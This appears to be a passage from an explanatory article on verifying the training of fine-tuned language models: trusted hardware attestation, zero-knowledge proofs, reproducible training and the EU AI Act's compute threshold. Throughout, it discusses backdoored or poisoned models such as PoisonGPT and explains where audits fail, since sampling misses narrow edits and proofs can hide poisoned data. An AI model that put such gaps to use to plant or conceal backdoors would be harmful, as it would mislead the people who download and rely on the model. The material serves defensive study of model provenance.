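1. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads.
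3. The chip signs this hash. A downloader can trace the signature back to the manufacturer and compare the hash with that of a published training program.
4. The training program hashes the base model, the data and the finished weights, and adds these hashes to the signed statement.

The hashes would reveal if the hobbyist had trained on different data from what she declared. They would also reveal an edit made after training, because her published weights would no longer match the statement. An ordinary signature can't reveal either of these if she is the signer.

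Training a language model also requires graphics chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA has extended the protected area to include them. The main processor and the graphics chips each produce a signed report, and the hardware encrypts the connections between them. The graphics chips release their keys only after the reports pass.

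Many machines don't have such chips. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most widely available protected areas are in ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the trainer uses normal graphics chips at full speed and records cryptographic fingerprints of the intermediate results. A protected processor later recalculates a sample of the work and checks the results against the fingerprints.

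Sampling is much better at catching widespread cheating than a narrow edit. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps and an auditor recalculates 50 of them at random. The auditor would have a more than 99% chance of catching a trainer who cheated on 100 steps, but only a 5% chance of catching one who altered the weights in a single step.

AICert was an early attempt to build a product on trusted hardware. Mithril Security, the company behind PoisonGPT, designed it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. According to Mithril Security, it used Trusted Platform Modules, which record hashes of a computer's software as it starts. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0*, from about a year after PoisonGPT, describes model cards that tie a model to its data and training process in a tamper-proof way. This version used virtual modules, which do the chip's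 job in software and are typically provided by the cloud company, so users would normally have to trust that company as well.

Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023) seems to have stalled. According to a listing of its code, the repository had 15 stars in May 2025 and hadn't changed since 25 June 2024. Others are still working on hardware-backed records, but some of these wouldn't show how a model was trained. For example, TRACE, a project hosted by the Linux Foundation, records the environment and policies under which an AI system runs.

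Mithril Security acknowledged that AICert proved only where a model came from, and that others would have to judge whether the code and data were trustworthy. The hobbyist's model would therefore get a valid certificate containing the hash of the poisoned recipe collection. A certificate also has to come from the training run, so nobody could have issued one for GPT-J in 2023, and both the genuine model and PoisonGPT would have lacked one.

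### Cryptographic proofs of training

Trusted hardware requires trust in the manufacturer and the chip's design, which a cryptographic proof avoids. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys the available systems, most of which use zero-knowledge proofs. These let a trainer prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or weights.

The trainer first publishes a commitment to the data and the starting weights. Like a hash, the commitment fixes these values without revealing them, but it also lets the trainer prove facts about them. The trainer then proves that, at every training step, the model processed the committed data and its weights changed according to the declared rule.

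Checking such a proof takes far less work than repeating the step. Most of the step consists of multiplying tables, which means adding up many products, and a method known as sumcheck can verify a long sum in a few rounds. Suppose a trainer claims that the numbers in a hidden table with the rows (2, 3) and (5, 1) add up to 11:

1. The trainer gives the row totals, 5 and 6. The checker confirms that they add up to 11.
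2. The checker picks a random number, say 4, and continues the row totals in a straight line. Row 0 is 5 and row 1 is 6, so row 4 would be 9.
3. The trainer continues each column in the same way and gets 14 and −5 for row 4. The checker confirms that these add up to 9.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 3, and continues this row from 14 and −5 to −43. The trainer must show that −43 agrees with the commitment.

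If the trainer had claimed a sum of 12, with row totals of 5 and 7, row 4 would have come to 13 instead of 9. The trainer would have had to lie again to match the 13, and the last value would almost certainly have disagreed with the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to LoRA fine-tuning. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also ties the proof to a public starting model and a list of datasets, and combines the proofs for all the steps into one. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider that proving a whole training run takes too much computation for large language models, so their *zkLLMPoT* proves a finished model's score on texts that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights.

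| System | What it proves | Model size | Time to make the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for commitments | 1.9–3.7 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | LoRA steps on declared data | Not reported, according to Xia and colleagues | 17–31 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds for the final proof |
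| Liang and colleagues | A score on chosen texts | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds for the main operations | Under 0.5 seconds |

Akgül and colleagues' times are much shorter than Liao and colleagues', but without a model size it is impossible to tell whether their system is faster. Liang and colleagues' figures come from tests of separate operations, not the complete system.

According to Xia and colleagues, proving a LoRA step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it. Liao and colleagues used one example per step. Proving a fine-tune on 1,000 recipes that way would take about 34 hours on their fastest model and 69 on their slowest, compared with a few minutes for ordinary training. If the trainer also had to make new commitments at every step, these times would rise to about 77 and 223 hours. A company with a strict customer might accept these times, but few hobbyists would.

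These systems also replace a model's usual arithmetic with arithmetic on whole numbers or fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. So the hobbyist presumably couldn't train her model the normal way and add a proof afterwards.

Liang and colleagues' method suits companies that keep their weights secret. Someone who has downloaded a model can run the test on it directly. In both cases, the score can miss a backdoor, as any benchmark score can.

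A proof of training would be just as valid for a poisoned recipe. It could even make poisoned recipes harder to find, because it lets the trainer keep the data private. The downloader would know that the model came from a particular dataset but couldn't read the data.

### Repeating the training

Someone with the base model, data and code can try to reproduce the fine-tune and compare hashes. This is usually too expensive for a large base model, but many community fine-tunes take only hours on one machine. The main difficulty is getting exactly the same weights.

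The cause is rounding, as in the GGUF conversions, but here the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A graphics chip adds many numbers at once, in an order that can vary between chips and sometimes between runs. Every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow.

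In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin called reproducing published weights practically impossible for this reason. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* likewise describes weights as generally non-reproducible, so an auditor can't be sure they came from the stated inputs. Both assessments now look too pessimistic, at least for people who plan from the start to make training repeatable. Xia and colleagues cite work that removes differences between hardware, so several providers can run the same calculation and compare results.

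If two providers disagree, a referee can find the first step on which they differ and rerun only that step. The referee compares their saved results halfway through, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 steps, this takes about ten comparisons. The method works if at least one provider is honest, but a downloader has to find several providers or rely on someone who has.

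Another approach takes less compute and only requires results to match approximately. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and the checker repeats a few sections and compares the results with the saved checkpoints. This gives statistical evidence, but it is poorly suited to narrow edits. The permitted difference has to be larger than the ordinary variation between runs, so a small edit may fall within the permitted difference.

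Repeating the hobbyist's training exactly would reproduce the backdoor. But an auditor who repeats it must have the recipes, and can at least search them or train without some of them. If one unknown contributor supplied 300 recipes, the auditor could train a second version without those and compare the two models using a method such as Diff Mining. If the rest of the training is the same, most of the difference should come from those 300 recipes. The auditor would have to suspect that contributor first, or repeat the test for many contributors.

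### Does the law require any of this?

Under the European Union's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider, so the European Commission (2025) set out a test in its guidelines.

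A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (broadly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). As an indication of this, the Commission uses whether the modification took more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The guidelines estimate training computation as

C ≈ 6 · P · D,

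where P is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and C is the number of arithmetic operations. One of their examples is a language model with 2.5 billion weights and 12 trillion training tokens, which gives about 1.8 × 10²³ operations. The threshold for modifying it is a third of that, or 6 × 10²².

Suppose the hobbyist fine-tunes this model on 1,000 recipes of 500 tokens each. That takes

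6 × 2.5 billion × 500,000 = 7.5 × 10¹⁵ operations,

which is eight million times below the threshold. She would have to train on more than 4 trillion tokens to cross it. Ten poisoned examples of the same length, used once, would fall short by a factor of 800 million.

If she couldn't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold would be a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. Her fine-tune would be far below both.

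The European Commission chose this measure because it expects modifications of that size to change a model significantly, though it acknowledges that few currently reach the threshold. Computation is a poor measure of how dangerous a narrow edit is, since adding a backdoor can take almost none. The wider test about capabilities and risk leaves some room to treat a small modification as significant, but an edit that makes a model give the wrong cooking temperature for chicken would be unlikely to meet it.

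The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls outside the rule. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would have to document only the modification and the data used for it. If they released the model under a free and open-source licence, they would usually be exempt from the technical documentation, but would still need a copyright policy and a data summary, neither of which involves checking the data for poison. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties, including adversarial testing.

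The hobbyist therefore has no provider duties under the AI Act for an ordinary fine-tune. The Act's definition also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, although a free model can count. If she builds her model into a cooking app, she may have separate duties as the provider of an AI system.

Hosting a model doesn't make the hub its provider. In an example from the European Commission, a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is the provider.

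Other laws can still apply to uploaders and hosting services. An uploader who deliberately plants a backdoor may be committing fraud or a computer crime, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. The base model's licence may also require the uploader to credit the original developer, which is probably the closest most hobbyists come to having a legal duty to say where a model came from.
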